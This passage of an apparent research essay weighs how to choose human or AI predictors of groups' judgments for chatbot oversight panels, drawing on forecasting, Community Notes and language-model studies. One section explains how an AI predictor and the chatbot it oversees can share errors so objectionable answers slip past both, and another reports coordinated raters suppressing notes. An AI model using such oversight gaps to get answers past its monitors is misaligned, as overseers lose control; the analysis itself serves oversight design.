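If relatives do no better than someone who knows only what most patients want, a hospital could use the majority's choice instead. Smucker and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do*. The surrogates had decades of personal knowledge but no tests or feedback, and they predicted no better than the majority's choice did. A developer would get the same kind of baseline by predicting the population average for every group.

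In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a more detailed version. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a particular patient was to want each treatment. The family would see this estimate when making the decision, and seeing it might also relieve some of the distress of having to guess.

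Critics object to the kind of evidence a patient preference predictor uses. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compared it to evidence of guilt based only on a person's membership in a group, which courts are reluctant to accept. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator because most religious women of her age do, the prediction gives no information about her own reasons. Defenders can reply that a patient who wants her wishes followed has good reason to prefer the more accurate method, whatever evidence it uses. But some patients would rather have a daughter decide than a computer, even if the daughter would choose wrongly and the computer would not.

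In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggested meeting the first objection with a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. They argued that such a system would be feasible and desirable, but did not test one.

The objection about naked statistics has less force against an oversight panel, because the panel's job is to estimate what percentage of a group would object. The objection would matter again if the developer used that estimate to decide how a chatbot should treat an individual member of the group.

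### Community Notes and the reward for predicting agreement

Community Notes comes closer than politics or medicine to selecting people by their record. Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings meet a standard that requires more than popularity.

Under the rules X had published by 2025, new volunteers could rate notes but could not write them until they reached a "rating impact" of 5. They gained points when a note they had rated later received a final verdict of helpful or not helpful that matched their rating, and lost points when the verdict contradicted it. Only ratings made before a note's verdict became public counted, so that nobody could earn points by copying the verdict.

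An algorithm decides the verdict. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the average level of all ratings. The algorithm estimates the other terms from the ratings themselves. Nobody tells it who is liberal or conservative, but raters who consistently disagree with each other end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. In this basic version, a note becomes helpful if its own helpfulness term reaches about 0.4.

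Suppose μ is 0.2 and two equally lenient raters have viewpoints of −0.7 and 0.7. A note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0 gets a predicted rating of 0.7 from both, and X shows it. Another note, with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.6, gets predicted ratings of −0.12 from the first rater and 0.72 from the second. No matter how many raters with similar viewpoints to the second approve of it, the algorithm will tend to attribute their approval to shared viewpoint, and X won't show the note.

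A volunteer who wants to earn points therefore has to predict which notes people on both sides will accept. This skill is useful to AI developers because someone who has it might also be good at spotting an answer about abortion that supporters and opponents would both approve of.

But this isn't the same as predicting a named group's judgments. A volunteer who knew that 90% of conservatives and 10% of liberals would find a note helpful would usually get no credit for it, because such a note rarely receives a verdict, and notes without a verdict don't affect anyone's points. Most notes never receive one. The scoring therefore leaves out many of the items on which groups disagree, which an oversight panel would most need to predict. It also doesn't measure whether someone understands evangelical Christians or teenagers, because the algorithm's viewpoint scale describes the main division among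 raters and not any particular group.

The 5-point threshold may also be easy to reach. Suppose a volunteer gains one point when a rating matches the verdict on a note and loses one when it doesn't, and 70% of verdicts are "helpful". A volunteer who rates every note helpful without reading it would gain an average of 0.4 points per verdict and typically reach 5 points after about 13 verdicts.

Rewarding people for matching the outcome also gives them a reason to hide what they think. A volunteer who finds a note helpful but expects others to reject it does better by rating it unhelpful or not rating it. If many volunteers reason this way, the verdict reflects what people expect others to say, and even a mistaken expectation can come true. Community Notes strengthens this incentive by giving raters who often disagree with the final verdicts less or no influence over later ones.

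Many volunteers have rated notes along partisan lines, even though this is a poor way to earn points. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that users of the program, then called Birdwatch, were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its author was on the other side politically.

Organized groups could also exploit the need for agreement. *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the algorithm with artificial raters and found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% could keep helpful notes it targeted from appearing. The simulation did not measure how often such attacks happen on X.

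Community Notes raters help produce the verdicts that determine their own scores. A test for overseers could avoid this weakness by scoring candidates against a separate, random poll of the target group, so that candidates couldn't change the correct answers by coordinating their predictions.

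## Forecasting tournaments and whether proven skill carries over to new questions

Forecasting is the best-studied case of choosing people by measured accuracy. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, funded a tournament in which teams competed to predict world events such as elections. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, scored thousands of volunteers and promoted the best.

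*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project selected its "superforecasters". A season lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. After each season, the project ranked people by their Brier scores, or by their earnings if they had traded in a prediction market, and invited the top 2% to work as superforecasters the following season. It did not consider their qualifications or personalities.

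### How well the top forecasters kept their lead

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reported that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. They did so even though people who come top of such a large field should lose much of their lead to regression to the mean.

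Selection was only one cause of the superforecasters' results, because the project also put them in teams with one another. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams outperformed every other group, and their members were more likely to share news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created," and credited their results to thinking ability and style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a better working environment.

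Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 and 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% in one season average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.4, selection alone would give them a substantial lead the next season, roughly one standard deviation above the mean. Any larger lead would have to come from practice, teamwork or extra effort.

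The superforecasters' lead may last for years. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues gave 17 superforecasters from the tournament and 423 ordinary online participants ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Both groups could win prizes for accuracy. The superforecasters' median error was lower by about a third of a standard deviation. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the others, so part of their advantage may have come from effort.

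Some of that effort would be less useful on an oversight panel. Tournament forecasters could revise their forecasts as news came in, and the accuracy of their last forecasts was more consistent across questions (a correlation of 0.83) than the accuracy of their first ones (0.68). A panel member predicting how abortion opponents will rate a chatbot's answer usually has no incoming news to follow, so the consistency of first forecasts is the better guide.

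### What happens to skill when the questions change

The proposal depends on how well scores on one set of questions predict scores on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected several relevant correlations. The last two rows come from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. Calibration means that events someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

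| What differed between the two scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the questions, split at random | 0.74 |
| The season, for forecasts scored directly | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| The season, for earnings in prediction markets | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Short-range or long-range questions | 0.53 for calibration, 0.44 for discrimination |
| Questions inside or outside the expert's specialty | 0.39 for calibration, 0.31 for discrimination |

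The studies measured accuracy in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. But skill clearly carried over much better to similar questions than to later seasons or other fields.

In the earlier example of 60 candidates whose errors averaged 20 points, the best ten averaged 12.5 on the selection test. Given the correlations in the table, their expected error would be about 14.5 points on similar questions and 17 to 18 points either a season later or outside their specialty. An overseer would often face both a new topic and a later date, which could reduce the advantage further.

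These correlations are for forecasts of events. They make it plausible that people also differ reliably in how well they predict groups' judgments, but they can't show how large or lasting those differences are.

### Which signs of skill are worth using

Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared past accuracy with other ways of finding good forecasters, using data on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure forecast more accurately. For measures based on people's forecasts, the researchers calculated the measure from one half of the questions and accuracy from the other half.

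| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Reasoning and number tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
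| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | −0.13 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on new questions, while people's opinions of their own expertise did not help predict it. Even the reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.27, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy. In Tetlock's study of experts, "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but foxes had no significant advantage in the open tournament.

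The results support testing candidates directly instead of relying on credentials. A developer might add a short reasoning test to narrow a large pool cheaply, but this could exclude people who know a particular group well. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in an evangelical church may predict evangelicals' judgments better than an outsider who scores higher on the reasoning test.

### Finding talent before the answers are known

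A forecasting question can take months or years to resolve. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, showed that researchers can identify good forecasters sooner by comparing them with one another. A simple version of the score is

distance from the crowd = average of (p − c)²

where p is a person's forecast and c is the crowd's average forecast for the same question. If individual errors mostly cancel out, c is close to the truth, and people who are close to c will usually be close to the truth too.

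In an experiment that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, 175 people forecast 11 political, economic and public health events, five times each at three-week intervals. The researchers split the events into a set of five and a set of six in all 462 possible ways. On average, the closeness of people's forecasts to the crowd's on one set correlated at 0.44 with their accuracy on the other. Himmelstein and colleagues found that small groups chosen for their closeness to the crowd, and even single forecasters chosen this way, could be about as accurate as much larger crowds.

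Scoring candidates by how close they are to the crowd's average fails when the crowd shares an error. In More in Common's survey, Republicans guessed on average that 52% of Democrats thought most police were bad people, when 15% did. A Republican who answered 52% would have gotten a perfect score, while one who correctly answered 15% would have been marked 37 points off. A developer using this method would reject the more accurate candidate. It would also reject a candidate who was the first to notice that a group's opinion had changed.

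Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that judging forecasters by their closeness to the crowd may mean overlooking accurate people with unusual views. They also note that, in the experiment, this measure was slightly better for identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. A developer could therefore use the measure to flag candidates who may be careless, then check their answers against a poll before rejecting anyone.

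Another measure, the contribution score, avoids penalizing people for being unusual. Researchers compare the crowd's error with and without a person's forecasts. If 19 people make the same forecast and a twentieth, equally skilled, makes a different one, the twentieth may improve the average more than any of the others. But researchers need the correct answers to calculate the score, so a developer would have to poll the target group.

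### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues had forecasters predict other people's answers. Their method, reciprocal scoring, is for questions that may never have a known answer, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. The organizer divides people with good forecasting records into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

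In the 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues compared 428 participants who could win a prize by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters with 423 whose prizes depended on the real outcomes. The two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than those of a third group whose prizes did not depend on accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes.

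This supports the proposal less than it first appears to. Superforecasters are usually close to the truth, so a person can predict their answers by trying to work out the truth. That wouldn't help predict whether evangelical Christians will object to a chatbot's answer about prayer, because their answer depends on their values. The experiment also measured how close people came to the real outcomes, not to the superforecasters' answers.

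In the summer of 2020, before that experiment, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if policy didn't change and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate or closing schools. Although the teams didn't communicate, their rankings of the policies by how many deaths they would prevent in 2020 correlated at 0.83.

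As a group, they also greatly underestimated deaths. Their median forecast with no change in policy was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when there were almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' agreement about the policies therefore did not mean that their forecasts were accurate.

Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to hold back what only they know. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. It follows that the best report is

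(α × own estimate + π × what the others are expected to say) / (α + π)

Suppose a candidate estimates that 30% of a group would reject an answer but predicts that the other candidates will say 50%. If matching the others counts three times as much as being right, the candidate scores best by reporting 45%. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 exercise, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but the difference averaged only about 15%. A developer can avoid this incentive to misreport by scoring candidates against a poll of the target group instead of against one another.

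### Experts and superforecasters predicting each other

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing whether people understand a group that disagrees with them. Its participants were 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, who could earn money for persuading others and for accurately predicting others' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

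Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as they would if they were projecting their own views onto others. The two sides had four months to discuss their reasons, but neither changed the other's views much.

Participants who predicted others' forecasts best also gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. They may have understood other people better, or they may have held more typical views. If most participants give low estimates, someone who assumes that everyone agrees with them will score well only if their own estimate is also low.

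This would matter a lot if a developer used the test to decide who qualifies and then asked those people for their own judgments. A test that seems to measure only understanding could fill the panel with people who think a danger is small. The developer could notice this more easily if it recorded candidates' own opinions and scored how well they predicted the judgments of several groups with opposing views.

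By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, so the superforecasters' skill had carried over to some extent. But superforecasters were worse than specialists at anticipating progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

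Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue." A developer should therefore check whether a panel's predictions are more accurate than the most recent poll of the same group on a similar item. If they aren't, the developer can use the poll and save the cost of the panel.

Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks by 2100, so their records were little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. Similarly, a panel member's good record on ordinary chatbot answers might not be a reason to trust their prediction about an AI agent that moves a patient's money.

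### How group judgments differ from world events

Predicting groups' judgments is in one way easier to test than forecasting. Events correctly given a 70% chance still fail to happen 30% of the time, so researchers need many questions to separate skill from luck. A poll of 400 people usually estimates to within about 5 percentage points the share of a group that rejects an answer, and it takes days instead of months. A selection test might therefore need fewer items than a forecasting season.

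Other differences make the job harder. Opinions shift, so a candidate's score describes how well they knew a group when they were tested. An oversight panel's decisions can also change the opinions it is trying to predict. For example, if a developer lets agents move patients' money and nothing goes wrong for a year, people who objected may stop objecting.

Groups have no settled opinion on some new items, so their answers can depend on how a poll is worded. Suppose 25% of a group object to the agent when a poll describes what it does, and 45% object when the poll also mentions its error rate. A prediction of 30% would be off by 5 points under the first wording and 15 points under the second. Forecasting tournaments try to prevent this problem by specifying in advance what will count as the outcome.

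Panel members should be able to say that a group hasn't made up its mind. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research by Bennett and Steyvers in which forecasters who more often skipped questions with no correct answer were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.46. A selection test could include a few items on which repeated polls give inconsistent results, and credit candidates who recognize them.

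Feedback is also scarce for the decisions that matter most. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes this problem for forecasts of global disasters, where accuracy feedback comes slowly. A developer can poll people about an imaginary agent that empties a patient's account, but those people may react differently when a real agent does this to someone they know. Practice on ordinary items may not make up for the missing feedback, since feedback didn't improve predictions about other people in Payne and colleagues' first experiment.

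### A study that would test the proposal

Researchers could test the full proposal in these steps:

1. Choose eight target groups and six topics. Set aside four groups and three topics that candidates won't see during selection, and publish in advance what result would count as success.
2. Poll 400 randomly chosen members of each of the other four groups on 60 chatbot answers about the other three topics.
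3. Ask 300 candidates to predict what share of each group rejected each answer and what share objected strongly. Record the candidates' own judgments too. Seat the ten with the lowest squared error, and seat a second panel of ten candidates picked at random.
4. Test both panels on new topics, on the original topics a year later, on the groups set aside, and on consequential items such as agents that handle medical money. Then test all four changes together, since an overseer may face them together.
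5. Poll fresh members of each group for the correct answers. None of them should have taken part in an earlier poll or sat on a panel. Poll another sample a few weeks later to see how settled the group's opinion is.
6. For some consequential items, chosen at random, tell panel members that their predictions will decide what the developer allows, and make this true. If their predictions move toward their own preferences on these items, they are skewing them.
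7. Recruit quota panels to judge the same items for themselves, with the same total budget.
8. Compare each panel's squared error for each group. Also count serious misses, such as predicting that under 10% of a group would object strongly when over 30% do.

The random panel separates the effect of selection from the effect of asking for predictions. If it does as well as the selected panel, the test hasn't found useful skill. Researchers should also repeat the procedure with other candidates, because one panel of ten could do well by luck.

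The equal budget could easily determine the result. Suppose a first-person judgment costs 25 cents, and a prediction costs 50 cents because it takes longer. The selection poll would cost $24,000 and testing the candidates $36,000. Ten predictors judging an item for four groups would then cost $20. If the panel judged 10,000 items, selection and testing would add $6 per item, for a total of $26. That would pay for 26 first-person judgments of each item from each group.

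If 30% of a group would reject an item, an estimate from 26 randomly chosen members would typically be off by 9 points. The ten predictors in the earlier example, with a shared error of 10 points, were off by about 11, so the quota panel would be more accurate. If the cost of selection were spread over only 1,000 items, the same money would buy 80 judgments from each group, and the quota panel would be much more accurate.

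The result reverses for groups that are expensive to reach. If each member's judgment cost $2.50, the selection poll would cost $240,000, and the predictors would cost about $48 per item over 10,000 items. The same $48 would poll only about five members of each group, and a poll that small would typically be off by 20 points. The study should therefore include both kinds of group, and its budget should include the later polls a developer would need to keep checking the predictors.

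It also needs many items. Suppose one panel's error is 3 points smaller on average, but the difference varies across items with a standard deviation of 12 points. Researchers would need about 125 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers will have 125 real high-stakes decisions, so most of the consequential items would have to be realistic but hypothetical.

The accuracy-selected panel would be the better choice if, with the topics, dates, groups and stakes all changed, it had a lower squared error than the equal-cost quota panel without more serious misses. It would also have to be more accurate than the random panel, the population average and the latest poll on a similar item. The quota panel would be the better choice if it was more accurate at the same cost, or if the selected panel's advantage disappeared on consequential items or once its predictions had real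 effects.

The results may well be split. If the selected panel predicted well on new topics but badly on new groups, a developer could choose different predictors for each group and keep polling those groups. If the panel was more accurate on average but missed harms that a group's own members noticed, that would favor the mixed design, which reserves seats for each group and uses the test to choose which of the group's members fill them.

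## Language models as rival predictors of group judgments

A trial of the proposal should also include a language model as a competitor. If accuracy is the only qualification for the panel, a developer has no reason to limit it to humans, and a model can predict judgments on thousands of items for less than one person's wages. In Amin and colleagues' study of toxic comments, models that estimated what percentage of a group would object usually had smaller errors than individual people did.

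### Everyday behavior in the United States

The most striking result in the models' favor comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 scenarios combining 37 behaviors with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans had rated how appropriate the behavior was in each scenario, from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four models to estimate each scenario's average rating, then compared the models' mean absolute errors with how far each participant's ratings were from the average.

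| Model | Mean absolute error, in points | Participants it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison is unfair to the humans because the models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions, which the researchers in effect scored as predictions. Someone who thinks it's fine to belch in a bar, but knows that most people disagree, would count as inaccurate. The study's standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If so, participants' honest ratings would be about 1.6 points from the average even if they all knew the average exactly.

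Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm rather than personal taste. That is probably partly true, but they also suggest that future studies give people and models the same prediction task.

The models also made some of the same mistakes. Americans gave kissing at the movies an average rating of 4.57, while the models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53, possibly because films and novels make it look more acceptable than it is. All four models rated mumbling at the movies much less acceptable than Americans did. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging the four models' estimates would leave much of the error.

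### One group at a time

Predicting a national average for familiar behavior is much easier than predicting one group's judgment of something new. Everyday scenarios vary widely in how acceptable they are, so a model can do well by knowing that fighting in church is bad and talking in the park is fine. People have also written about such behavior for centuries. A national average contains very little information about small groups. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a rise from 20% to 80% in the share of its members who reject an answer would move the national figure by less than 2 points.

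Three of the same researchers, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), later tried a harder version in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They had four models estimate the average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies, where more than 25,000 people had rated them. For each scenario, they checked how well each model predicted which societies were more accepting. The models' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey results. In the American study, GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average ratings across scenarios. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which behaviors Americans accept than which societies are more accepting of a given behavior.

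The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over the first two. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

The models also estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. By Cronbach's reasoning, a badly informed judge should shrink differences in this way, but most of these models should have shrunk them further. If predicted differences have a correlation of r with the real ones and are s times as large, the squared error, as a multiple of the error from predicting no differences at all, is

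1 + s² − 2rs

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, s is 0.47 and r is 0.33, which gives 0.91, a 9% improvement. The improvement is about 2% for the two GPT models and zero for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because they use averages across scenarios. Most of the people surveyed were students, and the survey means contain sampling noise, though correcting for it raised the models' correlations to no more than 0.40. Still, a developer who knew the worldwide average for each scenario could have assumed that all 90 societies were identical and done almost as well.

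### Exaggerated and flattened groups

When older models predicted American partisans, they exaggerated the differences. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared six models with human predictors on ten questions from a national election survey. They measured exaggeration with a number γ, which for Republicans works like this:

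predicted position = true Republican position + γ × (true Republican position − true Democratic position)

A perfect predictor has a γ of 0. Human predictors averaged 0.44, and the models' values ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, the average human predictor would place Republicans at about 5.9, and GPT-4, with a γ of 0.89, would place them at about 6.8. The question was about "the Republican Party", which might suggest its politicians more than its voters, but people and models answered the same question.

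One cause may be that models overstate how strongly opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025), 376 Americans responded to 64 statements on topics such as climate change and guns, and GPT-4o predicted people's answers to one statement from their answers to another. GPT-4o predicted fairly well which opinions go together, but many of the correlations in its predictions were close to −1 or 1, while the real ones lay between −0.65 and 0.76. Such a model would do worst on people with unusual combinations of views, such as evangelical Christians who want strict gun control.

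*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes two further problems. A model "misportrays" a group when its answers resemble outsiders' imitations of the group more than members' own answers. It "flattens" a group when its answers vary less than members' answers do. The researchers expected both problems because developers train models on online text, where mentions of a group often come from outsiders, and because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

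Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023. On questions about politics and about life as a member of the group, the models misportrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision in most comparisons. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. But the researchers found no misportrayal on rating tasks such as judging toxicity, which are closer to an overseer's job and where a person's identity made little difference to the answers.

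Flattening persists in more recent work. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), models used a narrower range of answers than people did on 75% to 99% of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of this comes from asking a model to play one person at a time. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions for 20 groups of Americans, defined by race, gender and ideology. When the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group, its answers were far too similar. When the researchers instead asked it what percentage of the group would give each answer, its predictions were more accurate in 77% of cases and about as spread out as the real answers. The survey results came out before the model's training data ended, which may have helped its predictions.

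A model can also match some groups more closely than others when nobody tells it whom to predict. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 11 models estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about behavior, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of 100 human annotators. Every model was closest to annotators under 40. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models were closest to those earning under $30,000. The annotators were also estimating other people's agreement, so the study shows which groups' guesses about the public the models came closest to, but not how well the models would predict each group's own views.

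Models make a different error when they predict how people react to someone who breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of prediction second-order social reasoning. In the study, 871 Americans read some of 450 scenarios and said what observers would do. Participants expected close friends and family to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. Six models predicted gossip, confrontation and other punishments too often, and they were least accurate about strangers.

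An overseer with this bias would predict too many objections and block harmless answers, whereas people in Amin and colleagues' study expected too few objections. But participants in Rai and colleagues' study reported what they expected observers to do, not what observers had done. People often overestimate how hostile others are, so the models may have been exaggerating estimates that were already too high.

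### Agents that represent individuals

A developer could give each person an AI agent that argues for them, instead of asking a model to predict a group. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the first two about equally fair.

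People can be satisfied with an agent that gets their views wrong, or dissatisfied with an accurate one that loses the argument. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between sending an agent and taking part in person.

A more direct test would be to have each person divide the budget privately and see whether the agent can predict the result. If someone chose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the agent predicted 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, it would have put a tenth of the money in the wrong place. The researchers would also have to decide whether the agent should predict the person's budget from before or after the process in which it represents them, because participants' own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 points over that process.

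An agent that has interviewed someone has an advantage over a panel member who predicts a group's views, since asking people what they think works better than imagining it. But the result could still be unfair to a group with brief, cooperative agents, even if they described its views perfectly. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence over the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. A panel that only reports percentages avoids this problem, because the developer decides in advance how to weigh them.

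### When the predictor and the chatbot make the same mistakes

A language model that predicts how people will react to a chatbot may have learned from much of the same text as the chatbot. If a new coded insult hardly appears in that text, the chatbot might use it as an ordinary phrase, and the predictor would then forecast no objections. Human predictors can also share blind spots, but theirs may be less likely to match the chatbot's.

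Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept something they should reject. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a chatbot and a predictor each fail to recognize 10% of the answers that a group would object to. If their errors are independent, 1% of those answers get past both, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.36, just over 4% do.

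Using a predictor from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another method it was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Developers should therefore give more weight to a predictor's accuracy than to who made it.

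However, more accurate models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

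Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than predicting groups. The most relevant correlations, the 0.29 to 0.60 that Strimling and colleagues found, are between predictors, not between a predictor and the chatbot it oversees. Human predictors wouldn't be completely independent of the chatbot, since chatbots learn from what people write. A developer could use the selection test to measure how much each candidate, human or model, overlaps with the chatbot, by checking which candidates recognize the objectionable answers that the chatbot failed to avoid. A slightly less accurate person who recognizes these answers may be more useful than another model.

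### Checking models against polls

Supporters of using models can reply that a developer doesn't have to trust a model, because it can score the model on the same poll items it already has for scoring human candidates. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) sensibly proposes that, at minimum, a simulated respondent should predict people's answers better than a simple table of how others with the same demographics answered. The polls should be newer than the model's training data, so that the data can't include the results.

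Poll results can also improve a model's predictions. In *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025), a model played many invented characters. The researchers chose and weighted the characters so that their combined answers matched the results of some questions in a survey, then used them to predict the rest. Across 14 American surveys, the mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per answer option. The method cost about 80 cents per survey, whereas the ten human predictors in the earlier cost example charged $20 for one item.

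The test questions came from the same surveys as the questions used for fitting, so the results are little evidence of how well a model would predict judgments about something unlike anything in a poll, such as an AI agent that moves a patient's money. The same limit applies to human predictors, so it doesn't by itself favor them. But it weakens the reply to the independence problem, because a developer can't use polls to find a mistake that the predictor and the chatbot share about something nobody has polled.

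A developer can check a predictor for contradictions without polling the group. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. A developer could similarly ask a predictor what percentage of a group would accept an answer and, separately, what percentage would reject it. If the figures add up to 130%, at least one is wrong. But a model that predicts 90% acceptance and 10% rejection passes the check, even if 60% of the group would reject the answer.

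### Sending people where the model does worst

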